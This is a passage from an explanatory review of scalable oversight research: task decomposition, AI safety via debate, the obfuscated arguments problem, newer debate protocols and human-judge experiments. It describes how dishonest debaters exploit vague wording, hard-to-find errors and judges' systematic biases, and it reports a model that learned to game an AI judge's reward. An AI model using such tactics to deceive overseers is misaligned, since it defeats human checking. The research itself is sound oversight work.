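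### Newer experiments with stronger models

Two 2026 studies tested people who didn't have the answers. In Xu, Dahmani and colleagues' *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts and answered them. It passed a part to a person when its stated confidence in its own answer was below 80%, then combined the answers into a final one. The researchers tested this on 191 questions that the model was especially unsure about.

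Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on questions that required finding facts. It didn't change on three sets of questions about detecting deception, and it fell by almost 42 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. The participants were not experts, so the hardest parts of the GPQA questions probably went to people who were less able to answer them than the model was. The figures for individual datasets are rough because the 191 questions were spread over eight datasets.

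In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method with 416 people on 3,957 questions. They counted the most common answer among three people as the human answer. This was right on 62.5% of questions without help and 64.5% when Gemini split the question into parts. Their figures imply that Gemini alone was right on about 63%, so people using the method did only about a point better than if they had always accepted Gemini's answer.

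The small overall gain came from questions that Gemini got right on its own, where human accuracy rose by 11.5 points. On questions it got wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, so people corrected the model on about 8% of all questions, compared with 13% when they worked without help. Their accuracy at recognising detailed but unsafe plans for an AI agent also fell, from 89.7% to 84.9%. Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons don't establish cause and effect.

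This probably happened because the model had already filled in most of the parts, so people were mostly reviewing plausible answers, and dividing the question gave them more of these to accept. On a set of questions about different cultures, the model had filled in 96% of the parts, and 86.5% of sessions had no blanks. Xu and colleagues found no such lopsided effect and report that their participants answered the parts without seeing the model's answers. But their paper also describes participants seeing the model's proposed answers, so the comparison is uncertain. A protocol that made people answer a few parts before seeing the model's answers would be worth testing.

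### How small errors add up

Suppose an answer depends on 20 steps, each with a 98% chance of being right. If errors are independent and any one of them makes the answer wrong, the chance of a correct answer is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Now suppose a checker catches and fixes 80% of the errors. The error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the chance of a correct answer rises to 0.996²⁰, or about 92%.

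| Assumption about the 20 steps | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|
| Nobody checks them | 67% |
| A checker fixes 80% of errors | 92% |
| The checker also spoils 1% of correct steps | 76% |
| A second checker independently fixes 80% of the remaining errors | 98% |
| The second checker misses exactly the same errors as the first | 92% |
| One checker, but 5% of questions rest on a false premise that the checker shares | 88% |

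The third row matters because correct steps greatly outnumber wrong ones, so a checker who wrongly "corrects" one good step in a hundred loses most of the benefit. This is a realistic worry, since Ought's participants rejected half of the true claims under one rule.

The assumption that any error makes the final answer wrong is often too strict. In the flood case, the price used for the barrier could be 10% too low and buying it would still be worthwhile. Assuming that errors are independent can also make the estimate too pessimistic. If the only errors come from a misunderstanding that spoils all 20 steps at once, and this happens on 2% of questions, the answer is right 98% of the time even without a checker.

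A mistake that the checker shares is more serious. In the last row of the table, the model and the checker both accept a false premise on 5% of questions. Checking the steps more carefully can't raise accuracy above 95%, because on those questions each step follows correctly from the false premise. Adding checkers doesn't help if they all accept the same premise.

Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Claude Sonnet and Gemini, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's, where zero would mean the errors were unrelated. A second model may therefore be a less useful checker than a person of similar accuracy. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, write that training a model to win human approval leaves behind the errors that human reviewers are least likely to notice. A reviewer who catches 80% of ordinary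 errors might catch far fewer of the errors that remain after such training.

### When the parts don't add up to the whole

Some questions depend on context that no single part contains. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but Wu and colleagues' model was given only the passage, and its output described a proposal of marriage. Ought's participants had a similar problem with a review that described activists as "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The quotations seemed to support a claim that the characters were at high school, but scattered details elsewhere showed that they were older.

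Giving each part more context can help, and Wu and colleagues gave the model its summaries of earlier passages, but they doubt that this is a complete solution. A novel may build up resentment between two characters through details too small to appear in any chapter summary, even though the resentment is a major theme. Wu and colleagues leave open which tasks can be split into parts.

Christiano and colleagues reply instead that the parts need only help a little, and that the trained model is free to learn ways of treating the problem as a whole. That may be a good answer for training, but it gives up the checkable parts that a deliberation protocol is supposed to provide.

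The choice of sub-questions can also mislead. In Xu and colleagues' deception tests, people had to decide whether an AI system in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini instead wrote sub-questions about the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice. A person could have answered them all correctly without considering whether the system was deceptive. In iterated amplification the person chooses the sub-questions, at least at first, but in both 2026 experiments the model chose them. Shi and colleagues tried to limit the problem by making the model state the overall aim and explain why each sub-question was relevant. A protocol could also let the reader add a missing sub-question before the model answers any.

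Finally, correct parts can lead to a wrong conclusion. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Press and colleagues in which models that answered every sub-question correctly still got the full question wrong about 40% of the time. Newer models probably do better. One remedy is to have someone check the final combination as a separate step, as Ought did, but people can miss errors there too. One of Ought's false claims was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims mentioned the film's politics, the ban and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading, but the reviewer was actually excited about its artistic treatment of history. Participants didn't notice that no subclaim linked the excitement to the politics. Ought found that people had similarly overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine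 false claims that its method accepted.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, think that combining evidence is a serious obstacle to using AI for safety research. Each finding may be correct within its stated uncertainty, but if the findings share assumptions or methods, treating them as independent makes the overall conclusion too confident. They argue that existing oversight methods, including debate, do not solve this problem well. The same problem could arise with the flood barrier. If the engineer's flood risk and the insurer's damage estimate both came from the single flood in the town's records, both would be wrong if that flood was unusual. A record that gives the source of each figure would at least let a councillor notice the overlap.

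## How does debate expose a weak justification?

Someone who checks an argument part by part may not have time to check everything, and may miss the weakest part. In a debate, an opponent chooses which part to challenge and has an incentive to find the weakest one.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game between two AI systems. Both answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most useful true information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question.

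"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AI systems debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure at any of these points and been wrong, so the debate continues until one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. Neither side lists everything in favour of its destination. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Bali was better than Alaska.

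### One path through the argument

Irving and colleagues use counting primes to show how much work debate can save a judge. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes among the 1,024 numbers from 0 to 1,023, when there are 172. Instead of the judge testing all 1,024 numbers, Alice must say how many primes are in each half of the range. The true figures are 97 in the lower half and 75 in the upper half, so if her figures add up to 173, at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong figure, Alice splits that half again, and so on until one number is left after ten splits. If that number is 1,001, which Alice has had to call prime, the judge only needs to check that 7 × 143 = 1,001.

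Each decision halves the range, so ten are enough for 2¹⁰ = 1,024 final claims and twenty for about a million. The judge also has to check that Alice's figures add up at each split, but never looks at the other 1,023 numbers. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have lost whichever path he chose. The judge can learn something about the whole argument from a single path only because Bob wanted to win and knew which path to choose. Irving and colleagues compare this to watching two strong players at Go, where a novice can't evaluate the opening move but can treat the final score as evidence of whether it was good.

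"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw an image and argued for different digits by revealing six pixels between them to a judge program that saw nothing else. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of digits correctly. In the debate, the honest program won 88.9% of the time if the dishonest one had to name its false digit in advance, but only 74.4% if it didn't. Much of the improvement over random pixels therefore came from making the dishonest program commit to a claim.

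Many real arguments combine several weak pieces of evidence, and refuting one of them may not change the conclusion. Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They expected people to find such debates hard to judge.

### What the complexity result assumes

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. For a question of length *n*, it might take *n*² or *n*³ steps, but not 2ⁿ. Such a program may be unable to solve a large puzzle but can easily check a completed one. Problems with solutions that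 are easy to check form a class called NP, and an adviser who only hands the judge a solution can help it answer only questions in this class.

Some claims have no short solution that Alice can present. To show that an opening move wins a board game, she has to show that she has a good answer to every reply Bob could make. For a question *q* and a judge *H*, such a claim has the form ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …). This means that Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge accepts her case.

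If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfectly played debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems include playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns, and counting the primes in a range too large to search.

The theorem requires both debaters to play perfectly, even if finding the best statement takes enormous computation, and the judge to apply the rules without error. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect trainable systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Most later research is about what happens when the debaters have limited computing power or the judge makes errors.

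### When people debated physics problems

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how OpenAI tested debate in late 2019 with people as debaters and judges. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but confusing problems. One problem is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts (it stays the same). One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

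Free-text debates didn't work reliably, even when bright and motivated judges spent about an hour on them and could talk to the debaters. Dishonest debaters pretended not to understand awkward questions, asked questions of their own and kept repeating the most persuasive part of their case. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. Sometimes a dishonest debater split the problem up misleadingly, so that each claim was true but together they pointed to the wrong answer.

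The team responded with stricter rules. In each round, both debaters simultaneously write an argument of two to four claims, using no more than 250 characters. They then object to parts of each other's arguments. A debater must either concede an objection, which then becomes part of the argument, or challenge it. The next round covers only one of the challenged objections. The debate ends when no challenged objections remain or it reaches a set depth, and whoever wins the last, very narrow round wins the whole debate. To make the test harder, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

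These rules made vague language a bigger problem. One debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, "its displacement increases" and water spills over the side of the tub. If the opponent disputed the increase, the debater could say that "the iceberg" meant only the ice, which does sink lower. If the opponent disputed the spill, the debater could say that "the iceberg" included the air, since water would spill only if the total displacement increased. It was difficult to explain this switch to a judge within the character limit.

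Barnes and colleagues' solution was cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent taken just after the opponent wrote the disputed text. The copy doesn't know where the debate went next, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. If copies answer consistently, the honest debater knows which claim to attack. If they don't, the honest debater can quote the contradiction to the judge. People can't be copied, so the team let human debaters go back to an earlier round, settle the disputed meaning and replay the debate from there. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions would take exponential time to check.

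This is the closest precedent for a deliberation protocol, because the researchers added each rule after watching people exploit its absence. However, they changed the rules as they went and reported no accuracy figure for the final version. Cross-examination seemed to them to help, but they didn't show that judges reached the 90% target.

### Errors that nobody can find

Barnes ran into a harder problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. She was confident that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt further. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but even though she had written it herself, she couldn't find the faulty step.

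The honest side could still have presented the perpetual motion argument and hoped the judge found it more convincing. But then the judge would have had to weigh two whole arguments against each other, which is what debate is meant to avoid.

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*, in which a dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They had no solution and thought the problem might also limit iterated amplification.

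In the prime-counting debate, suppose Bob knows that 173 is too high but can't tell which half of any range has the wrong figure. If he guesses at each of the ten splits, his chance of reaching the one false claim is 1 in 1,024, and he would need about 710 debates to have an even chance of finding it. A bigger lie is easier to catch. If Alice's total were too high by eight, with the excess spread over eight numbers, his chance would be 1 in 128. A rule against arguments that are too long to check wouldn't solve the problem, because it would also rule out correct ones.

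### Replies to obfuscated arguments

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) removed the need for an all-powerful honest debater. One model writes out its reasoning in full, its opponent flags a step as wrong, and the judge asks a person about that step. The opponent can check every step because each is small enough for a person to assess. If solving the problem takes *T* steps, the honest side's work grows only slightly faster than *T*, while the number of human judgements stays constant. This holds even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power.

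Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts a legal contract, of which a person would read a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was. They also extended the proof to human judgements that vary at random, and used proof-checking software to verify the main theorem for that case.

The approach works only if the models can write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check, and can accurately predict what the person would decide. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the first condition is a serious limitation because reasoning that is short for a model may be far too long to write out in steps small enough for a person. The debaters would then have to divide the argument up and explore only one branch, which brings back the obfuscation problem.

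*Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a different approach, in which Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then has to dispute one of his estimates as too high or too low. Bob doesn't have to identify a false sub-claim. Suppose that one of ten sub-claims is false and neither side can tell which. Bob can put each at 90%. Alice wants to argue that one of these estimates is too low, but as far as she can tell, each sub-claim really is 90% likely to be true. Bob's estimates already cast doubt on a conclusion that needs all ten to be true.

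This method works only if the honest side has a stable argument, meaning that small errors in the estimates wouldn't change the conclusion. A long chain of reasoning that fails if any step is wrong is not stable. Some true claims may have only unstable arguments, so the method excludes many obfuscated arguments without showing how to judge them.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that the proof guarantees performance only on average over many questions, so debate could still fail on a particular one. Bob's winning strategy may also depend in complicated ways on how Alice chooses to cheat.

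Li and colleagues developed a simpler protocol without these two weaknesses, though it needs the same kind of stable argument. Suppose Alice makes a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob doesn't need to know which ones. A random pick from the 66 will be one of them about a quarter of the time, and ten different random picks will include at least one about 96% of the time.

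If Alice had claimed only 50 supporting papers, one false example could have overturned her claim, and Bob might have had to check all 50 to find it. In Li and colleagues' protocol, he can object that her argument is too sensitive to a single error, and she loses. This rule seems reasonable when every paper requires a human judgement that could be wrong.

Deeper arguments still take many debates to check. If the debaters divide the claim five times and Bob has a one-in-four chance of choosing correctly each time, he reaches a false final claim in one debate out of 1,024. He would need about 3,000 debates to be 95% sure of finding one, which is still far fewer than the 9.5 billion final claims in a tree with 99 branches at each of five levels. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's decisions but no information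 about how they reach them.

| Protocol | What the opponent does | What must be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Picks a false branch at each split | The opponent can identify the false branch, however much computing that takes |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Points to a wrong step | The models can write out the argument in steps a person could check |
| Prover-estimator debate | Gives each sub-claim a probability | The conclusion survives small errors in the estimates |
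| Li and colleagues' protocol | Picks a sub-claim at random or objects that the argument is too sensitive | The argument is stable, and there is time to repeat the debate |

### What the judge reads and gets wrong

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out the minimum number of bits of a debate that the judge needs to read, called the debate query complexity. For any problem that debate can settle efficiently, this number grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. For example, Alice writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. If the calculation has about a million steps, the judge needs to read 20 bits to learn which step Bob means and three more to check it. When an answer depends on every part of the input, the judge can't read much less than this, because the minimum also grows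 with the logarithm of the input's length.

This result is about how much the judge has to read, so it doesn't measure how long a person needs to understand the disputed step. It also assumes all-powerful debaters, so Bob can always find the error. An obfuscated argument, whose error Bob couldn't find, would defeat the method however little the judge had to read.

Even if Bob finds the error, the judge may not recognise it. Voudouris, Witte and Akata studied judge hacking, in which debaters exploit a judge's biases, and showed that a dishonest debater could win if the judge makes systematic errors (summarised in Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*).

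Suppose a judge correctly judges 99% of the 1,024 final claims in a debate tree. If the errors are random, repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict will correct most of them. But if the judge always gets the same ten claims wrong, a dishonest debater can build an argument whose only false claim is one of those ten. The opponent can then lead the judge directly to that claim and still lose. Debate therefore depends on the judge's accuracy on the claims a dishonest debater would choose, which an average score doesn't measure.

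Kenton and colleagues found a similar weakness when they read debates on a logic task that an AI judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had decided wrongly. In 11 of 12 cases, the judge's own faulty logic caused the error, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that rhetorical tricks such as unnecessary jargon can also sway people, moving their verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them.

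Voudouris and colleagues suggest that a diverse jury could reduce the problem, though how much it would help depends on whether the jurors make different mistakes. According to a formula in *SLMJury* (2026), the variance of a panel's error is proportional to [1 + (K − 1)ρ] ÷ K, where K is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Seven judges with uncorrelated errors would reduce the variance by 86% compared with a single judge. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 for Claude Sonnet and Gemini, and at that level seven judges would reduce the variance by only 34%. Carro and colleagues found that increasing AI juries from three members to seven didn't significantly improve their accuracy.

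### One model arguing against itself

Deliberation protocols often ask a single model to raise objections to its own draft answer. The model can follow many of the rules that researchers developed for debate. It can commit to a precise claim before looking for objections, attach each objection to a specific step, and record whether it concedes or disputes each one. It can also work out, without an opponent, how small a change would reverse its conclusion, as it did with the yearly flood risk in the barrier example.

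Cross-examination is easier with AI models than with people, because software can start a fresh copy of the model at any point in the record. The council could show several copies only the insurer's figure of 30 million and the reasoning up to that point, then ask each whether the figure includes lost business. If the copies disagreed, the model would have to define the damage more precisely before anyone relied on the result.

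In a debate, the judge can learn something from an opponent's silence. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two people argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. If Alice says that a certain pixel is green and Bob doesn't reveal it to prove her wrong, he has effectively admitted that she is right. A single model has no opponent's incentive to attack its answer as hard as possible, so when it leaves one of its own claims unchallenged, the claim may be true, or the model may not have examined it. A reader therefore can't rely on the one objection the model chose to discuss and may have to check all 1,024 final claims.

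A second copy of the model can have an incentive to find flaws in an answer if developers reward it only for overturning that answer. It doesn't necessarily add knowledge, since it probably has the same blind spots. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that a model trained alone on an AI judge's approval learned to exploit the judge, and that training with an opponent reduced this. Asking a model to argue both sides and score them without that kind of reward is a poor substitute, especially since *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) found that models were overconfident about winning even against copies of themselves.

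A 1992 result in complexity theory shows that a single untrusted adviser, with no opponent, can prove any true answer to a PSPACE problem to a polynomial-time judge who asks suitable random questions. But the problem must have an exact mathematical definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in their paper on doubly-efficient debate that the result fails when the answer depends on human judgements that the judge can only look up, and that competition between two advisers makes efficient checking possible again.

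Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly as a way to train models. Once trained, a model can answer without a debate. This training might make the answer more honest, but the council would still have no objections to read and no disputed step to check.

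## Do people judge better after reading a debate between AI systems?

Experiments since 2022 on whether people reach better verdicts after a debate found no benefit at first and a moderate one later. Whether debate helps depends largely on what it is compared with. People usually do better with a debate than with a single AI system that argues for the wrong answer half the time. There is much less evidence that they do better with a debate than with the underlying evidence alone, or than by accepting the model's own answer.

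### Short debates that did not help

The earliest of these experiments used human writers in place of AI systems. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for the right or the wrong answer to questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Each argument came with up to three quotations. The researchers then gave 194 people 90 seconds per question to choose between two answers, with the story in front of them but no time to read it all. For some questions people had only the story, for others they also had quotations supporting each answer, and for the rest they had the story, the quotations and the arguments.

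Quotations made people more accurate, but adding arguments didn't improve accuracy further. Accuracy was 63–70% with the story alone, 72–74% with quotations added, and 68–72% with both quotations and arguments, with each range reflecting different ways the researchers had picked the wrong answer. People also favoured the side with more material. Each extra quotation made them about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, and ten extra words of argument added about 1 point. Of 91 people who answered a follow-up survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, in some cases after finding them misleading.

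Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because the writers had worked independently, so neither side answered the other. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added rebuttals from ten writers. The researchers kept the 16 best judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. The judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, and 72.2% with the arguments and rebuttals as well. When the researchers rewarded them more for abstaining if unsure, the figures were 66.7% and 64.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

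This was a demanding test for debate, because the judges who saw no arguments still had well-chosen quotations for both sides and could search the story. The later experiments with human judges withheld the story and had no quotations-only condition, so they can't separate the benefit of the arguments from the benefit of the evidence that the debaters find.

### Debates about a story the judge could not read

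In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues hid the whole story from the judge. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. In each round a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation that software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

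Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The debates were also shorter (2.7 rounds compared with 4) and on average revealed only 3.5% of the story.

The judges' scores were worse than their accuracy suggests. A judge scored log₂ *p*, where *p* was the probability the judge gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time the judge extended the session. Someone who said 50% at the start and stopped would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so after a consultancy they scored worse than that, even though they were right three times out of four. The penalty for extending sessions lowered the averages by at most about 0.2. Most of the rest came from confident mistakes, since a judge who was 95% sure of the wrong answer scored −4.3.

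In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply to the other. In consultancies, judges usually went wrong because they couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. These percentages are rough because each condition had only about 25 wrong verdicts. The comparison was also not fully controlled, since Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy months after the debates began.

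Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and it was unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. When it was the consultant, judges chose the right answer 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong one, but only 74% of the time if it argued for the right one.

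*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. The debaters were copies of GPT-4 Turbo. For each turn, the model wrote 16 candidate arguments, and the software kept the one that a second model rated most persuasive. The 21 human judges, who had passed a training and selection phase, gave 953 verdicts. They were right about 60% of the time without help, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. After reading a fixed debate transcript, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of questions, and they were right on 94% of those.

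Khan and colleagues also tested, with AI judges, how the persuasiveness of the AI systems affected accuracy. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, because the extra skill helped the honest side more than the dishonest one, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. If that pattern holds elsewhere, debate should become more useful as models improve, and relying on a single model's advice should become riskier.

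Even so, a language model that could read the stories answered 92.5% of the questions correctly on its own. The question sets differed slightly, but a person who accepted that model's answers would probably have done better than the 88% people achieved by judging debates. Debate was worth the effort here only for someone with reason to think the model might not answer honestly.

### Why a hidden text is an easier test

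When researchers hide a story from the judge, the judge lacks only information, which a debater can supply. Once the honest debater quotes the decisive sentence, the judge understands it as well as the debaters do, and the software guarantees that the sentence appears in the story. But a person supervising a more capable system may have all the evidence and still not understand it.

In the flood barrier example, if two AI systems disagree about whether the insurer's damage figure includes lost business, a line from the insurer's report could settle it for any councillor. But no quotation will settle whether 3% is the right discount rate, so the councillor has to follow an argument about public finance. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on verified quotations. Without them, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story that made its answer right.

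Judges also have no prior opinions about a story they haven't read. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge began with a probability between 45% and 55%. People asking about vaccines or flood defences rarely start out so undecided. Kenton and colleagues, using AI judges, found that debate was little better than having the judge answer directly when there was no text hidden from the judge.

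### Claims that people already had opinions about

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on 121 true or false claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks are worse than surgical masks at blocking viral and bacterial aerosols. From 650 candidates, they chose 68 judges, 34 with mainstream views about the pandemic and 34 sceptics. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with reference sources to cite, and the judge could question them over three rounds. The researchers ran 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

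| Group in Rahman and colleagues' study | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptics | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both among people with mainstream views and among sceptics. The "+15.2% accuracy" given for the mainstream group in the paper's summary is debate's lead over consultancy in percentage points, not the change from before the debate to after it. About half of that lead exists because consultancy made the mainstream group less accurate. Among sceptics, debate's lead over consultancy was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). There was also no clear evidence that debate's advantage differed between the groups in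 a model that allowed for repeated judgements by the same person (p = 0.13).

Consultancy hurt accuracy mostly by persuading people to give up right answers. In 140 sessions, a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who began with the right one, and about half of those judges ended up wrong. People with mainstream views switched from right to wrong answers in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. The two methods didn't differ significantly in how often people switched from wrong to right answers, in comparisons of judges with low, moderate and strong initial confidence.

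Judges' confidence was also more realistic after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, which is only slightly better than always saying 50%, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is much worse.

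### A test with no hidden text

Carro and colleagues ran a study without the hidden text, which was accepted at the 2026 NeurIPS machine learning conference. They conducted five experiments with 507 people recruited online and used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters. The questions covered ten scientific and technical subjects, such as nuclear fusion and lab-grown embryo models. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them and lost interest. Each participant chose an answer, read one three-round debate and chose again.

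In the main debate experiment, accuracy among 92 people rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). In the consultancy experiment, accuracy among 80 people went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Average confidence rose by about 10 points after debate and 16 points after consultancy, even though accuracy had not improved after consultancy.

The starting figures are low partly because of how the experiments were designed. Carro and colleagues first asked people what they believed about the general subject, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist at all. They then balanced each experiment so that roughly half the participants held a false general belief, randomly discarding some responses where necessary. The accuracy figures therefore measure how a deliberately mixed group responded to a debate, not what the public knows.

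After reading the debate, 57.6% of people chose the right answer, which is low for a choice between two answers. With 92 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. In two other experiments, people read the same kind of debate before a discussion. Their gains were smaller, from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, and neither was statistically significant on its own. Across all three groups, which included 324 people, the share of correct answers rose from about 48% to 59%. That gain of about 11 points is probably a better estimate of the effect than the 16 points in the main experiment.

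It is harder to say how much better debate was than consultancy. The significant result compares the same people before and after a debate, and the paper reports no direct test between the debate and consultancy groups for human judges. A rough test using the published percentages gives a p-value of about 0.25 for final accuracy (57.6% after debate, 48.8% after consultancy). For the change in accuracy, the p-value is about 0.03 before any correction, but the debate group started 10 points lower and had more room to improve. The number of people who changed their minds is more informative.

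| Condition in Carro and colleagues' study | Began right, ended wrong | Began wrong, ended right |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

Debate corrected mistaken people no more often than consultancy did. Its advantage came from people who were already right, most of whom stayed right. This matches the COVID-19 results. A simple explanation is that a consultant assigned the wrong answer meets no opposition, whereas a debate always includes someone defending the right one. By the same reasoning, debate's advantage should shrink when the alternative is an ordinary chatbot that gives its best answer and is usually right.

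Carro and colleagues did not report how often Claude Opus 4.5 would have answered these questions correctly, so nobody can calculate the deference baseline. It was probably high, since several older or smaller commercial models answered between 84% and 93% of the questions correctly without reading a debate, far more than the people who had read one.

Another experiment tested whether reading a debate on one question helped people answer a different question on the same subject. Of the 89 participants, 58.4% answered correctly, which was not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transferred, because the result was almost the same as in the main experiment. But the uncertainty range for the difference between the two results runs from 15 percentage points worse to 13 points better, so the data are also compatible with little or no transfer.

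### Voting helped more than discussion

Carro and colleagues also sorted participants into 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate but hadn't necessarily spoken to each other. The share of groups whose majority answer was right rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, the share rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both increases were significant.

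The weighting contributed little. Weighted voting was ahead by two groups out of 72 both before and after the debate, so the gain was 19.4 points with or without weighting. Much of the gain is expected from the arithmetic of majority voting. If three people are each right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*). For *p* = 48% this is 47%, and for *p* = 59% it is 63%. Voting moves a group's accuracy further from 50% than that of its members, which makes the group slightly worse when they are below 50% and better when they are above it.

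Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In one experiment, small groups of people talked for 3 to 10 minutes with a neutral coordinator after reading the debate. Accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. In another, each person exchanged messages with two AI models that argued for opposite answers, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant change. On this evidence, a council using several readers would do better to collect their verdicts before the meeting than to rely on the meeting to improve them.

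### AI judges were less predictable

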